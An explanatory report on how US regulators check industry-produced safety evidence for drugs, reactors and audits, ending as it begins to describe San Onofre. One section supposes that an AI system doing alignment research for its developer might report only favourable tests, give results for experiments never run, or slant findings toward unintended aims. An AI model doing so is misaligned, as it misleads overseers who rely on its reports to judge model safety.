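# Regulator review of industry-generated safety evidence in drugs, nuclear power and finance

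## Why do regulators rely on safety evidence that companies produce?

In the United States, most of the evidence that a drug is safe comes from the company that wants to sell it. The company that runs a nuclear reactor supplies the calculations showing that the reactor can survive an accident, and the managers of a public company prepare the accounts that its investors read. Outsiders then check this material. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drug trials before a drug goes on sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors. Private audit firms examine company accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms. These decades-old arrangements now interest people who work on artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies use their own AI systems to research whether their models are safe.

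The company under review has a different name in each industry. For drugs, the sponsor runs the clinical trials (tests in people) and applies for approval. In nuclear power, the licensee holds the licence to operate a reactor and must show that the reactor meets safety limits. In finance, the issuer has publicly traded securities, such as shares or bonds, and must have its accounts audited.

A government could run safety tests itself instead of letting companies supply the evidence in their own case, but the FDA mostly doesn't. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* page says that its drug centre does some limited research on standards for quality, safety and effectiveness but leaves the testing of drugs to the companies. One reason is cost. Many candidate drugs fail, and a government that ran all the trials would pay for all the failures. Even checking samples of what goes on in a nuclear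 plant takes a lot of staff time. The NRC's basic inspection programme, which does this, takes thousands of hours for each of the country's 95 operating reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

Companies also know more about their own operations than regulators do. A nuclear licensee's staff are in the plant day and night and know which valves have leaked. The NRC (2004), in a letter to Congress's audit agency, wrote that it "must rely heavily on our licensees" for complete and accurate information. The NRC was defending itself at the time, because two years earlier the licensee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had found extensive corrosion on its reactor vessel that NRC oversight had missed. The remark is partly an excuse, but it is also a fair description of how the NRC gets its information.

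The law also puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may market a new drug without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets the FDA refuse an application that contains too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. The FDA can therefore keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. Gaps in the evidence count against the company, so it has a good reason to fill them.

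Similar rules apply in nuclear power and finance. An applicant for a reactor licence must first meet the federal requirements, and must agree to give the NRC whatever technical information the agency decides it needs. Under PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the standard that sets out auditors' general duties, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence about a set of accounts must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the job.

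Companies arguably should produce the evidence even if the government could afford to. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, treats reactor safety as primarily the licensee's responsibility and oversight as the NRC's. If the NRC did the safety calculations itself, a licensee could blame the NRC for any mistake in them, and nobody outside the NRC would be left to check its work.

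The drawback of relying on a company's evidence is that the company profits from a favourable result. A sponsor cannot sell its drug until the FDA approves it. A licensee loses revenue whenever its reactor is shut down, and managers often hold shares in the company whose profits they report. These incentives do not make them dishonest, but safety evidence involves many judgement calls, such as which patients to leave out of an analysis or how fast a crack will grow, and the people making them work for a company that would prefer a particular answer. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and should allow for possible bias in management and in themselves.

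### The three chains of checking

**Drugs.** The sponsor tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and sends the results to the FDA. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists reviews them and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. The FDA aims to act on a standard application within ten months, or within six if the drug would be a significant improvement for a serious condition.

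The FDA recently changed how much evidence it expects. For a long time it generally wanted two well-designed clinical trials, so that chance or bias in one of them would not decide whether a drug was approved. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Prasad and Makary, two senior FDA officials, announced that the default would be a single trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies, data on a related disease or results from similar drugs. The law has allowed this since 1997. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes how the FDA built the same approach into draft guidance after the announcement. A second trial, with different patients and doctors, was a check on the first, so with only one trial, more depends on how well the FDA examines it.

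The FDA reviews most trial evidence before a drug is sold. One exception is accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must then run further trials while the drug is on sale, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

Before licensing a nuclear reactor, the NRC reviews the safety of the design and the applicant's ability to build and run the plant. It then inspects the plant directly for as long as it operates. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, dated January 2020, inspectors have had offices at every plant since 1977 and live nearby. Specialists from the NRC's other offices add 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant every year. Because the inspectors cannot look at everything, they use risk and past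 experience to choose which plant activities to sample.

Part of this later oversight still relies on the company's own data. Every three months, each plant calculates a set of performance indicators and sends them to the NRC, which combines them with its inspectors' findings. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025. If a licensee breaks the rules, the NRC can issue a notice, impose a fine, or change, suspend or revoke the licence. The inspection programme may soon become less demanding. In a paper asking the commissioners to approve changes, NRC staff cited a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens" in reactor oversight.

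In finance, the management of a company that issues securities prepares its financial statements. A private audit firm, paid by the company, then gives an opinion on whether the statements are fairly presented "in all material respects", meaning free of mistakes large enough to matter to investors. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

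The audit firm must register with the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects firms and can discipline them. Under the U.S. Code, it must annually inspect firms that regularly audit more than 100 issuers, and inspect other firms at least once every three years. It picks most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, and the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* says the firm has no say in the choice. More than 1,600 firms are registered with the PCAOB. In 2024 its staff inspected over 230 of them and reviewed over 900 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*.

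The PCAOB checks audits and sees the companies' accounts only indirectly. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the work. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, they have no direct access to the issuer's management or books. Their most serious class of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence for it. The accounts may still be correct, and the inspectors often cannot tell whether they are.

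The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, oversees the PCAOB. It appoints and removes the PCAOB's board members and approves its budget and rules. In early 2026, the SEC removed four of the five members and cut the budget, as the law firm Parker Poe reported in *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026).

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it | When |
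|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials of a new drug | Sponsor | FDA | Mainly before sale |
| Reactor safety analyses and operating records | Licensee | NRC | Before operation, then throughout the plant's life |
| Financial statements | Issuer's management | Private audit firm | Every year |
| The auditor's working papers | Audit firm | PCAOB, under the SEC | After the audit, for a sample of audits |

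Reviewers have the most power before a product is in use, because the company earns nothing from it until they are satisfied. But that is also when they know the least about it. A rare side effect may not show up until far more people take a drug than took part in its trials. Later reviewers can examine how the product has performed in use, but by then patients, neighbours or investors may already have been harmed, and withdrawing the product is hard on everyone involved.

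### Error, selection and fabrication

Company evidence can mislead a reviewer in three ways, and a method that catches one may miss another. Suppose, for example, that a sponsor tests a blood-pressure drug on 400 patients at 20 hospitals, giving half of them the drug and half a placebo (a dummy pill).

The first possibility is honest error. For example, a programmer might unknowingly swap the treatment codes for one hospital, so that its placebo patients count as treated and its treated patients count as placebo. A reviewer who independently analyzes the original data has a good chance of finding the mistake, because the codes won't match the hospital's records of who received what.

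Now suppose the codes are right but the drug doesn't work. The sponsor measured 20 different outcomes, the drug came out ahead on one, and the report presents that one as the purpose of the trial. This is selective analysis or reporting. If the outcomes are unrelated, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Every number in the report is true, so repeating the calculation would only confirm it. To find the problem, a reviewer needs the trial's original plan and the 19 results that the sponsor left out. A company can also do this with whole trials, by running several and submitting only the best. Partly for this reason, FDA rules require an applicant to include reports of all the investigations of the drug that it sponsored, a requirement the agency kept when it revised its rules in *New Drug and Antibiotic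 Regulations Part 3*.

Trial data can also be fabricated, and the sponsor may be a victim of the fraud. For example, a hospital may receive a fee for each patient it enrols, and a staff member may make up blood-pressure readings for 15 people who never came in. The false readings are recorded alongside the real ones, so even a careful recalculation will include them. Odd patterns in the numbers sometimes reveal fabrication, but the surest test is to go to the hospital and look for the patients' records. Reviewers use the term "data integrity" to mean that records are complete, accurate and traceable to what somebody observed.

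The rules partly reflect these differences. Auditors must look for significant misstatements "whether due to error or fraud". The NRC requires a licensee's information to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Completeness matters because a report can be accurate in every line and still omit important facts.

### The same problem in AI research

Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as people intend. It includes testing whether a model deceives its users and finding training methods that make it less likely to. In AI-generated alignment research, AI systems do much of the design, coding, experiments or writing. The companies in question are developers, which build the most capable AI models, called frontier models.

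When a developer asks one of its AI systems to test whether a new model is safe to release, the developer is in much the same position as the sponsor of a drug trial. It has the model, the computers and the records of the experiments, and it makes money if the model is found to be safe. The AI system's report could contain a bug in the scoring program, describe only the tests that went well, or give results for an experiment that never took place. An outsider who read only the report would struggle to tell. Unlike in a drug trial, the system doing the research may also be closely related to the model it is testing, or even be the same model, so it may have the same blind spots. If it had acquired aims that its developer did not intend, it might also slant the results without anyone at the company wanting it to. If the outside reviewer used a similar AI system to check the work, the result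 could be a shared error, which is a mistake that appears in both the company's analysis and the reviewer's check because they rely on the same data, tools or assumptions.

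## How does the FDA rework a sponsor's clinical-trial data?

When a sponsor applies to sell a drug, it sends the FDA the data on each patient along with its own report of the results. FDA statisticians can repeat the sponsor's analyses and run others that the sponsor didn't choose. This reanalysis can catch honest errors and selective reporting but is much less likely to catch invented patients, so the FDA also sends inspectors to trial sites.

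### From the trial plan to the decision

The FDA gets involved before there is data to rework. Sponsors usually meet FDA staff after their mid-sized trials, which look for early signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and before the large "pivotal" trials that test whether the drug works. They discuss the protocol, which is the plan for running the trial, and the statistical analysis plan. The analysis plan specifies the primary endpoint, which is the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds, and how the sponsor will account for patients who leave early. A sponsor can also ask the FDA to agree to a protocol in writing, and that agreement holds unless an important scientific problem emerges after the trial begins.

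At this stage nobody knows which choices will favour the drug. If the sponsor later changes its endpoint or drops a group of patients, reviewers can compare the new analysis with the plan and ask why.

After the trials, the sponsor submits its application, with most of the trial data in standard electronic formats. One set of tables holds what trial staff recorded for each patient, such as blood-pressure readings and side effects. A second set holds what the sponsor worked out from those records, such as whether a patient met the definition of improvement. Because all sponsors use the same layout, a reviewer can trace a figure in the report back to the readings behind it without first learning how each company organizes its files.

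The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the FDA can refuse to file it, and the sponsor must fill the gaps and apply again. If the application passes, the FDA writes to the sponsor within another two weeks about any problems it has already noticed. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the ten-month target for a standard review starts after the 60 days, so the process takes about a year.

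Medical and statistical reviewers then work through the application together, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an FDA web page archived in 2009. A medical reviewer who recalculates a result and gets a different answer from the sponsor's will probably ask the statistician for a further analysis. Reviewers also send the sponsor questions throughout the review. They may ask it to explain strange laboratory values or to run a new analysis to their instructions.

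Each reviewer writes an evaluation and a recommendation. A division or office director reads these, makes a decision, which may overrule the reviewers, and explains it in a memo. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends the sponsor a complete response letter, which lists the reasons it cannot approve the application as it stands.

### What reviewers recompute

Reviewers often start by checking which patients the sponsor included in its analysis. A sponsor may leave out patients who missed too many doses or turned out not to have the disease, and call the rest "evaluable". A reviewer who disagrees can choose a different set of patients and test the drug's effect again. The usual benchmark is the intention-to-treat population, everyone assigned to a treatment whether or not they took it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but removing patients afterwards can make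 them differ.

Reviewers also look at subgroups, such as older patients or those with heart disease, partly to see whether the benefit is limited to some of them. They are suspicious of a favorable result in one subgroup if the sponsor has looked at many, since a few will do well by chance. Pooling the patients from several trials into one analysis makes the estimate more precise because the sample is larger, but it can hide a trial that failed.

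FDA reviewers read some patients' records individually. Federal rules require the sponsor to submit the case report form, the record that trial staff filled in, for every patient who died during a trial or left because of a side effect, including patients on placebo. A medical reviewer might find that a death the sponsor attributed to an existing illness could have been due to the drug.

The FDA can reanalyze only the data that a trial recorded. When FDA reviewers assessed MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2024, they found that trial staff had not consistently recorded effects such as euphoria. The FDA had wanted that information to judge whether people might abuse the drug.

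### An example: patients who drop out

Most long trials lose some patients, and the result can depend on what the analyst assumes about those patients. In an invented example, a sponsor gives a blood-pressure drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200, and counts a patient as a success if their blood pressure is below a target after 12 weeks. Forty patients drop out of the drug group and 20 drop out of the placebo group.

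| How the analyst treats dropouts | Successes on drug | Successes on placebo | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 96 of 160 (60%) | 81 of 180 (45%) | 15 points | 0.006 |
| Counts them as failures | 96 of 200 (48%) | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | 7.5 points | 0.13 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the drug did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. To calculate it, the analyst first divides the difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. A ratio above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The ratio here is 0.15 ÷ 0.054, or about 2.8, when the analyst leaves the dropouts out, and 0.075 ÷ 0.050, or about 1.5, when the analyst counts them as failures. The same records therefore give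 the sponsor a clear success under the first rule but no convincing result under the second.

Leaving the dropouts out assumes that they would have done about as well as the patients who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because the drug made them dizzy. Counting them all as failures may be too harsh if some left only because they moved house. A reviewer can instead use a tipping-point analysis, which finds how poorly the drug's dropouts would have to have done before its advantage is no longer statistically significant. Suppose the 20 placebo dropouts would have succeeded at the same 45% rate as the other placebo patients. The drug's advantage is then significant only if at least 14 of its 40 dropouts, or 35%, would have reached the target. The reviewer can then read the records of those 40 patients and judge whether 14 successes is plausible.

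### Relenza: two regulators, one set of trials

Two regulators judged the flu drug Relenza on the same three main trials, but only the FDA reworked the data, so the case shows unusually clearly what reanalysis adds. *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking* (Mulinari and Davis, 2017) compares the FDA's documents with those of Sweden's Medical Products Agency, which led the assessment for the European Union.

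The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, ran the trials during the 1997–98 flu season and measured how long patients took to get over their symptoms. Some patients turned out not to have flu, so the company analyzed the confirmed cases separately.

| Trial | Patients | Days saved, all patients | Days saved, confirmed flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | 455 | 1.5 (p = 0.011) | 1.5 (p = 0.004) |
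| Europe | 356 | 2.5 (p < 0.001) | 2.5 (p < 0.001) |
| North America | 777 | 0.5 (p = 0.228) | 1.0 (p = 0.078) |

The North American trial was the largest, and it failed. Glaxo argued that it was only less positive than the others, since its p-value of 0.078 was close to significance, and sent the FDA a list of other outcomes on which the drug had done better. Michael Elashoff, the FDA's statistical reviewer, tried different tests and endpoints, and the apparent trend disappeared in most of them. Barbara Styrt, the medical reviewer, gave the list little weight because the company had picked a few good results from many analyses.

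Glaxo also offered to pool the trials, which would have produced a statistically significant benefit of 1.5 days in confirmed flu cases, but the FDA refused. Elashoff had found that the drug's effect differed between the trials by more than chance would explain. He thought this might be because patients in the North American trial used almost twice as much relief medication as those in the European one. Styrt found that the trials had different entry rules and used different flu tests.

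The Swedish agency also noticed the failed trial and raised it among 42 questions to Glaxo. But a single clinician did the main assessment, largely from the company's summaries, and the agency did not generally reanalyze data. It accepted Glaxo's explanation without new data to support it. Since 2001 the European label has given the pooled figure of 1.5 days. The American label describes the trials separately and notes that the North American result was not significant.

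The two labels also contradict each other on complications of flu, such as pneumonia. This mattered because governments were stockpiling flu drugs partly to prevent complications. In Glaxo's pooled analysis, 22% of the Relenza patients had complications, compared with 29% of those on placebo, and European regulators put this result on the label. FDA reviewers read the case report forms and found that the trials had recorded complications in different ways. They also objected that the category mixed pneumonia with much milder problems such as sore throats. The FDA still holds that the trials showed no consistent difference.

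Relenza is only one drug, and neither the company nor the Swedish assessor agreed to an interview. Some of the later differences between the labels also came from different evidence. European regulators added a claim about patients with lung disease based on a new trial, which Glaxo does not seem to have sent to the FDA for that purpose. But the two sides disagreed about pooling the same data, and ICH guidelines that both had adopted advised caution about doing so.

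FDA reviewers still disagreed about Relenza after reanalyzing the trial data. Elashoff pointed out that more than 70% of the trial patients had flu, while probably fewer than 20% of the people who would get the drug in practice would have it, so the trials overstated its real benefit. His medical colleagues sided with Glaxo and focused on the confirmed flu cases. The FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 against recommending the drug, but the agency approved it, partly because it wanted another flu drug in case viruses became resistant to the existing ones. The reviewers' work did make the label more cautious.

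A 1997 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* pooled two earlier Relenza trials and described fever as an entry requirement in both. FDA reviewers went back to the original protocols and found that the trials had different rules about fever, which readers of the medical literature could not have known. According to Mulinari and Davis, the FDA then stayed out of the long public argument about flu drugs, and researchers on both sides cited the agency's conclusions without mentioning that it had rejected pooling.

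### What agreement between regulators proves

European regulators have since tried the FDA's approach. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the European Union, began a pilot in which companies volunteered their patient-level data. The agency wanted to learn how useful and practical it would be to do its own analysis of the data, and planned to cover about ten applications in up to two years.

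The FDA and the EMA rarely disagree about new drugs, although they might be expected to if reanalysis makes such a difference. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports on a study in which officials from the two agencies compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies initially agreed on 91%. In eight cases the EMA approved a drug that the FDA initially turned down, and in one case the reverse happened. After sponsors reapplied or asked for another review, agreement rose to 98%, with two drugs still in dispute.

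Both agencies approve most of the applications they decide, so they would often agree even by chance. Two regulators that each approved 95% of applications at random would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The initial disagreements were often due to timing. Sponsors tended to apply to the FDA first, and the EMA often saw additional trials or longer follow-up. Most of the FDA's approvals on a second attempt came after the sponsor sent it data the EMA already had.

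Counting approvals also misses disagreements about what a drug does. Relenza would count as agreement because both sides approved it. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 study of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by fast routes, found that in 19 of 28 cases the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis. The agencies also agree less when the evidence is thin. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared the agencies' decisions on 21 uses of cancer drugs that at least one of them had approved through a special route for limited data. The EMA had not approved four of these uses, and the FDA had not approved one.

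Agreement between the two agencies is therefore fairly good evidence that an error or unusual standard at one of them seldom decides whether a drug reaches patients. It does little to show that the drug works, because both agencies review the same sponsor's trials. If a trial measured the wrong outcome or a hospital made up its readings, both agencies could make the same mistake.

### One trial instead of two

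FDA reviewers could see that Relenza's results were inconsistent because they had three trials to compare. If they had seen only the European trial, Relenza would have appeared to shorten flu by two and a half days. Under the FDA's new default of one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, reviewers of some drugs will no longer have several pivotal trials to compare.

Prasad and Makary, who announced the change, put the chance that one trial will wrongly favour an ineffective drug at 250 in 10,000, and the chance that both of two trials will at about 6 in 10,000. They argued that better biological evidence now makes up for much of the difference, and that reviewers can examine a trial more closely when it is the only one. The second argument is reasonable up to a point, but even the closest examination of the European Relenza trial would not have revealed what happened in North America.

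A second trial also gives the sponsor a backup if the first trial's data are ruined. In Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, Chew and Hauke suppose that each trial has a 4% chance of a practical failure, such as badly stored drug supplies, that ruins its data. If the failures are independent, a sponsor with two trials has a 0.16% chance of ending up with no sound data, compared with 4% for a sponsor with one.

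The new default was already common practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. According to the medical news outlet AJMC, about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the past five years relied on a single study. AJMC expected the policy to matter most for common diseases, where two trials had remained more usual.

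As of December 2026, the detailed rules are still a draft. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a sponsor with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA expects a highly persuasive trial to have very little missing data, so dropouts like those in the example above could weaken a sponsor's case more than before. For severe or rare diseases, though, the agency may accept a looser significance threshold if the sponsor justifies it and the FDA agrees in advance. The EMA has accepted single trials with exceptionally strong results since 2001, but in September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

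Both officials who announced the policy have since left their posts. Makary resigned as FDA commissioner earlier in 2026, and on December 1 Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency was about to get another temporary head.

### Rejection letters and AI tools

The FDA publishes its reviews of many drugs it approves, but it has usually kept its reasons for rejecting drugs private. Companies have told the public little about them. Morrison's *An Incomplete Response* (Life Science Leader, 2026) describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the letters gave for not approving the drugs.

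In 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, and later promised to release new ones promptly. It paused publication in April 2026, after lawyers for an unnamed drug company petitioned for changes, and resumed in July. In October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the case for publishing the letters. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported in November that the releases seemed to have stopped again. For now, outsiders cannot count on learning what reviewers found wrong with a drug the FDA turned down.

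FDA staff have also begun to use AI in their reviews. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, a tool built on a large language model (an AI system that generates text), to help employees summarize side-effect reports, review protocols and write code. The next month, employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies. In December 2025 the FDA added agentic tools, which can carry out multi-step tasks, and made their use optional for staff.

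A statistician who uses such tools to write code can test more assumptions about dropouts in the same time. But a reviewer who uses them to summarize the sponsor's report, and doesn't go back to the data, is in much the same position as the Swedish assessor of Relenza, with the added risk that the summary is wrong.

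## How does the NRC check reactor safety analyses with its own codes?

FDA reviewers can reanalyze data from a drug trial, but nobody can break a large pipe in a working reactor to see whether the fuel survives. A licensee has to use a safety code to calculate what would happen. A safety code is a computer program that simulates how a reactor behaves in normal operation and in accidents. NRC staff can check the licensee's answer with a confirmatory analysis, in which they simulate the same accident with the agency's own tools.

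### What a safety analysis must show

A safety analysis covers a list of things that could go wrong and shows that the plant would stay within the NRC's limits in each case. One of the most important is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. Even after the nuclear chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat (decay heat), so the cladding gets hotter until emergency systems bring water back to it.

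NRC rules limit the highest calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). Near that temperature, the zirconium alloy in most cladding reacts quickly with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it.

The peak temperature depends on the size and location of the break, how soon the pumps start and how much heat the fuel holds. The licensee doesn't know in advance which combination is worst, so it analyzes many. It may use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or it may calculate a realistic answer and add an allowance for uncertainty.

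### Approving the code, then its use

The NRC usually reviews this work in two steps. The company that developed the code first submits a "topical report", which explains the equations, compares the code with experiments and lists the accidents the code is meant to analyze. If NRC staff approve the method, they often attach conditions, such as a range of pressures or a type of fuel. A licensee can then cite the approved report, and the staff check that the licensee has met the conditions and that the inputs describe its plant.

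Approval of a code for one kind of reactor does not automatically extend to another. GE's code TRACG has separate topical reports on its equations, its tests and several of its uses, including one on loss-of-coolant accidents in older boiling-water reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has applied to build a small reactor of a new design, the BWRX-300, at Clinch River in Tennessee. *Safety Analyses*, a chapter of the NRC's 2026 review of that application, lists a further report on using TRACG for the BWRX-300. NRC staff also handled the loss-of-coolant method of NuScale, another small-reactor company, separately from the chapters on its reactor design.

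This saves the NRC from reviewing the same equations for every plant, but a mistake in an approved code can affect every plant that uses it. The conditions only help if somebody checks that the licensee has met them, and inadequate checking was part of the problem at the Maine Yankee plant in the 1990s.

### The NRC's codes

No single NRC code covers a whole accident. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* page describes a set of codes, each of which produces results that other codes use as inputs.

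| Code | What it calculates | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | How neutrons behave in the fuel, how much decay heat it gives off and what radioactive material it contains | FAST, TRACE, PARCS and MELCOR |
| PARCS | Power in each part of the reactor core as time passes | TRACE |
| FAST | Temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel and cladding | TRACE |
| TRACE | Flow of water, steam and heat through the reactor | Comparison with limits such as 2,200°F |
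| MELCOR | The course of a severe accident and the radioactive material it releases | A further code that estimates people's radiation doses |

For a loss-of-coolant accident, FAST supplies the condition of the fuel when the pipe breaks, and SCALE supplies the decay heat. TRACE then calculates how the water escapes and the temperature rises. PARCS runs inside TRACE because power and water flow can affect each other from one second to the next. Errors in the FAST or SCALE results carry into TRACE. For example, if SCALE underestimates the decay heat, TRACE will probably underestimate the cladding temperature. Analysts use MELCOR for accidents in which cooling fails and the fuel melts.

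### A confirmatory analysis, step by step

The staff cannot rerun every analysis, so they first choose an accident. Yarsky (2011), of the NRC's research office, described the groundwork for one such choice in *Applicability of TRACE/PARCS to MELLLA+ BWR ATWS Analyses*. Owners of some boiling-water reactors wanted to run them at up to 120% of their original power with as little as 80% of the normal water flow through the core. Yarsky considered two versions of an accident in which a fault occurs and the control rods then fail to shut the reactor down. In one, the power might swing violently enough to damage the fuel. In the other, the steam might overwhelm the pool of water meant to condense it.

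The next step is to decide which results matter, such as the temperature of the cladding or the pool, and then rank the physical phenomena that drive them. The way steam bubbles form in the core strongly affects the power swings. Yarsky checked that TRACE had equations for each high-ranking phenomenon and that somebody had compared those equations with experiments.

Four phenomena needed separate discussion because some comparisons had shown minimal or insufficient agreement. They included core stability and the way fuel dries out and gets wet again, both central to the first accident. Yarsky still concluded that TRACE and PARCS represented all the most important phenomena reasonably well or better, which suggests that deciding whether a code is good enough takes some judgement.

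To model a plant, analysts divide its pipes, pumps and core into small volumes and enter the dimensions and settings of each. They check that the model reproduces normal operation before they simulate an accident. The results can depend on how finely they divide the plant, so they may try volumes of different sizes.

NRC staff then vary the inputs. In a hypothetical case, a licensee calculates a peak cladding temperature of 1,950°F and the NRC calculates 2,080°F. Both are below the 2,200°F limit, but the NRC's result reduces the margin from 250 degrees to 120. Delaying the emergency pumps by a few seconds raises the NRC's result by 20 degrees. Assuming that heat passes less easily from the fuel to the cladding raises it by 140 degrees, to 2,220°F, which is over the limit.

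The staff can then send the licensee a formal question about how it chose its heat transfer figure and which experiments support it. The answer may show that the NRC's model was wrong, since either code could be at fault when the two disagree. The NRC presents these variations mainly as a way to focus its staff's review on the inputs that matter most.

### Testing codes against experiments

Developers validate a code by comparing its predictions with measurements from experiments. Some experiments isolate one process, such as boiling in a heated channel. Others use a scaled-down copy of a whole reactor system, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, to see how the processes interact. A good match increases confidence in the code, but a full-size reactor may not behave like a small copy, and the experiments may not cover the conditions of the accident being analyzed.

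This is a particular problem for new designs. Fuel companies are developing cladding that should survive accidents better. The NRC expects codes for this cladding to be based on less data than codes for today's fuel, which makes their results more uncertain. The NRC is using results from a German-led experimental programme to test how MELCOR models one new cladding alloy.

The Clinch River reactor raises a similar difficulty because few boiling-water reactors have worked the way it does. It has no pumps to push water through its core and relies on natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, called the shortage of operating data on stability "a validation data gap" in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026). The committee wanted tests on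 the first plant to confirm the calculations, but it supported the construction permit because operators can run those tests during startup.

Users also find mistakes in codes long after the NRC has approved them. Federal rules require companies to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Numerical Advisory Solutions' *RETRAN-02 Code Trouble Reports* (2024) lists 11 problems that users or the company's own engineers reported after the release of one version of this industry code. The company rated none of them as reportable to the NRC.

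One of the 11 came from the South Texas nuclear plant. The new version started a simulation with the water in a steam generator at 61% of its range, while an older version had started it at 71%. The engineer who assessed the problem wrote that the water level has a significant effect on most results, but he rated the problem as not reportable because users routinely compare the level with a known target and this user had noticed the difference. His reasoning is probably right for a careful user, but it makes safety depend on users noticing the code's errors.

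The NRC gives its codes for simulating water and steam to partner countries, which test them and report errors in return, according to the agency's *Computer Codes* page, archived in 2012.

### When two codes can share a mistake

Confirmatory analysis is optional, and the NRC describes it as a tool that it "may use". In the safety analysis chapter of the Clinch River review, NRC staff based their conclusions on TVA's application, its later submissions and an audit of the underlying calculations. The staff read closely enough to notice that some of the calculations carried the name of a plant in Ontario, and they accepted the documents after TVA replied that both plants use the same standard design. But reading a company's calculation is a weaker test than repeating it with a different code.

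Even when the NRC runs its own code, it gets the plant's dimensions and equipment settings from the licensee. If the licensee has recorded the wrong pipe diameter, both the licensee's simulation and the NRC's will contain the error. Only an inspection of the plant or its original records is likely to reveal it.

The NRC's codes and the companies' codes are often related. The NRC built TRACE by combining older programs from two families, TRAC and RELAP. GE's TRACG also descends from TRAC, and NuScale's code descends from RELAP. Developers of different codes also tend to test them against the same experiments, because large experiments are expensive and rare. If an old equation or measurement is wrong, the company's code and the NRC's could agree on a wrong answer. Related codes do share errors. At least four of the 11 problems on the RETRAN list first came to light in a sister code, RETRAN-3D,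 and the engineers then found them in RETRAN-02 as well.

Agreement between TRACE and TRACG is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated codes, but it still has some value. Different teams have been changing the two codes for decades. A second team that builds its own model can also catch typing errors, poor assumptions and use of a code outside its proper range, even if the codes share an origin.

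### San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in California is a good example of what an independent calculation can find, although in this case the calculation came after the damage. The licensee, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in its two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the separate water around them, making steam that drives the turbine. If a tube bursts, radioactive water can bypass the containment building and escape.

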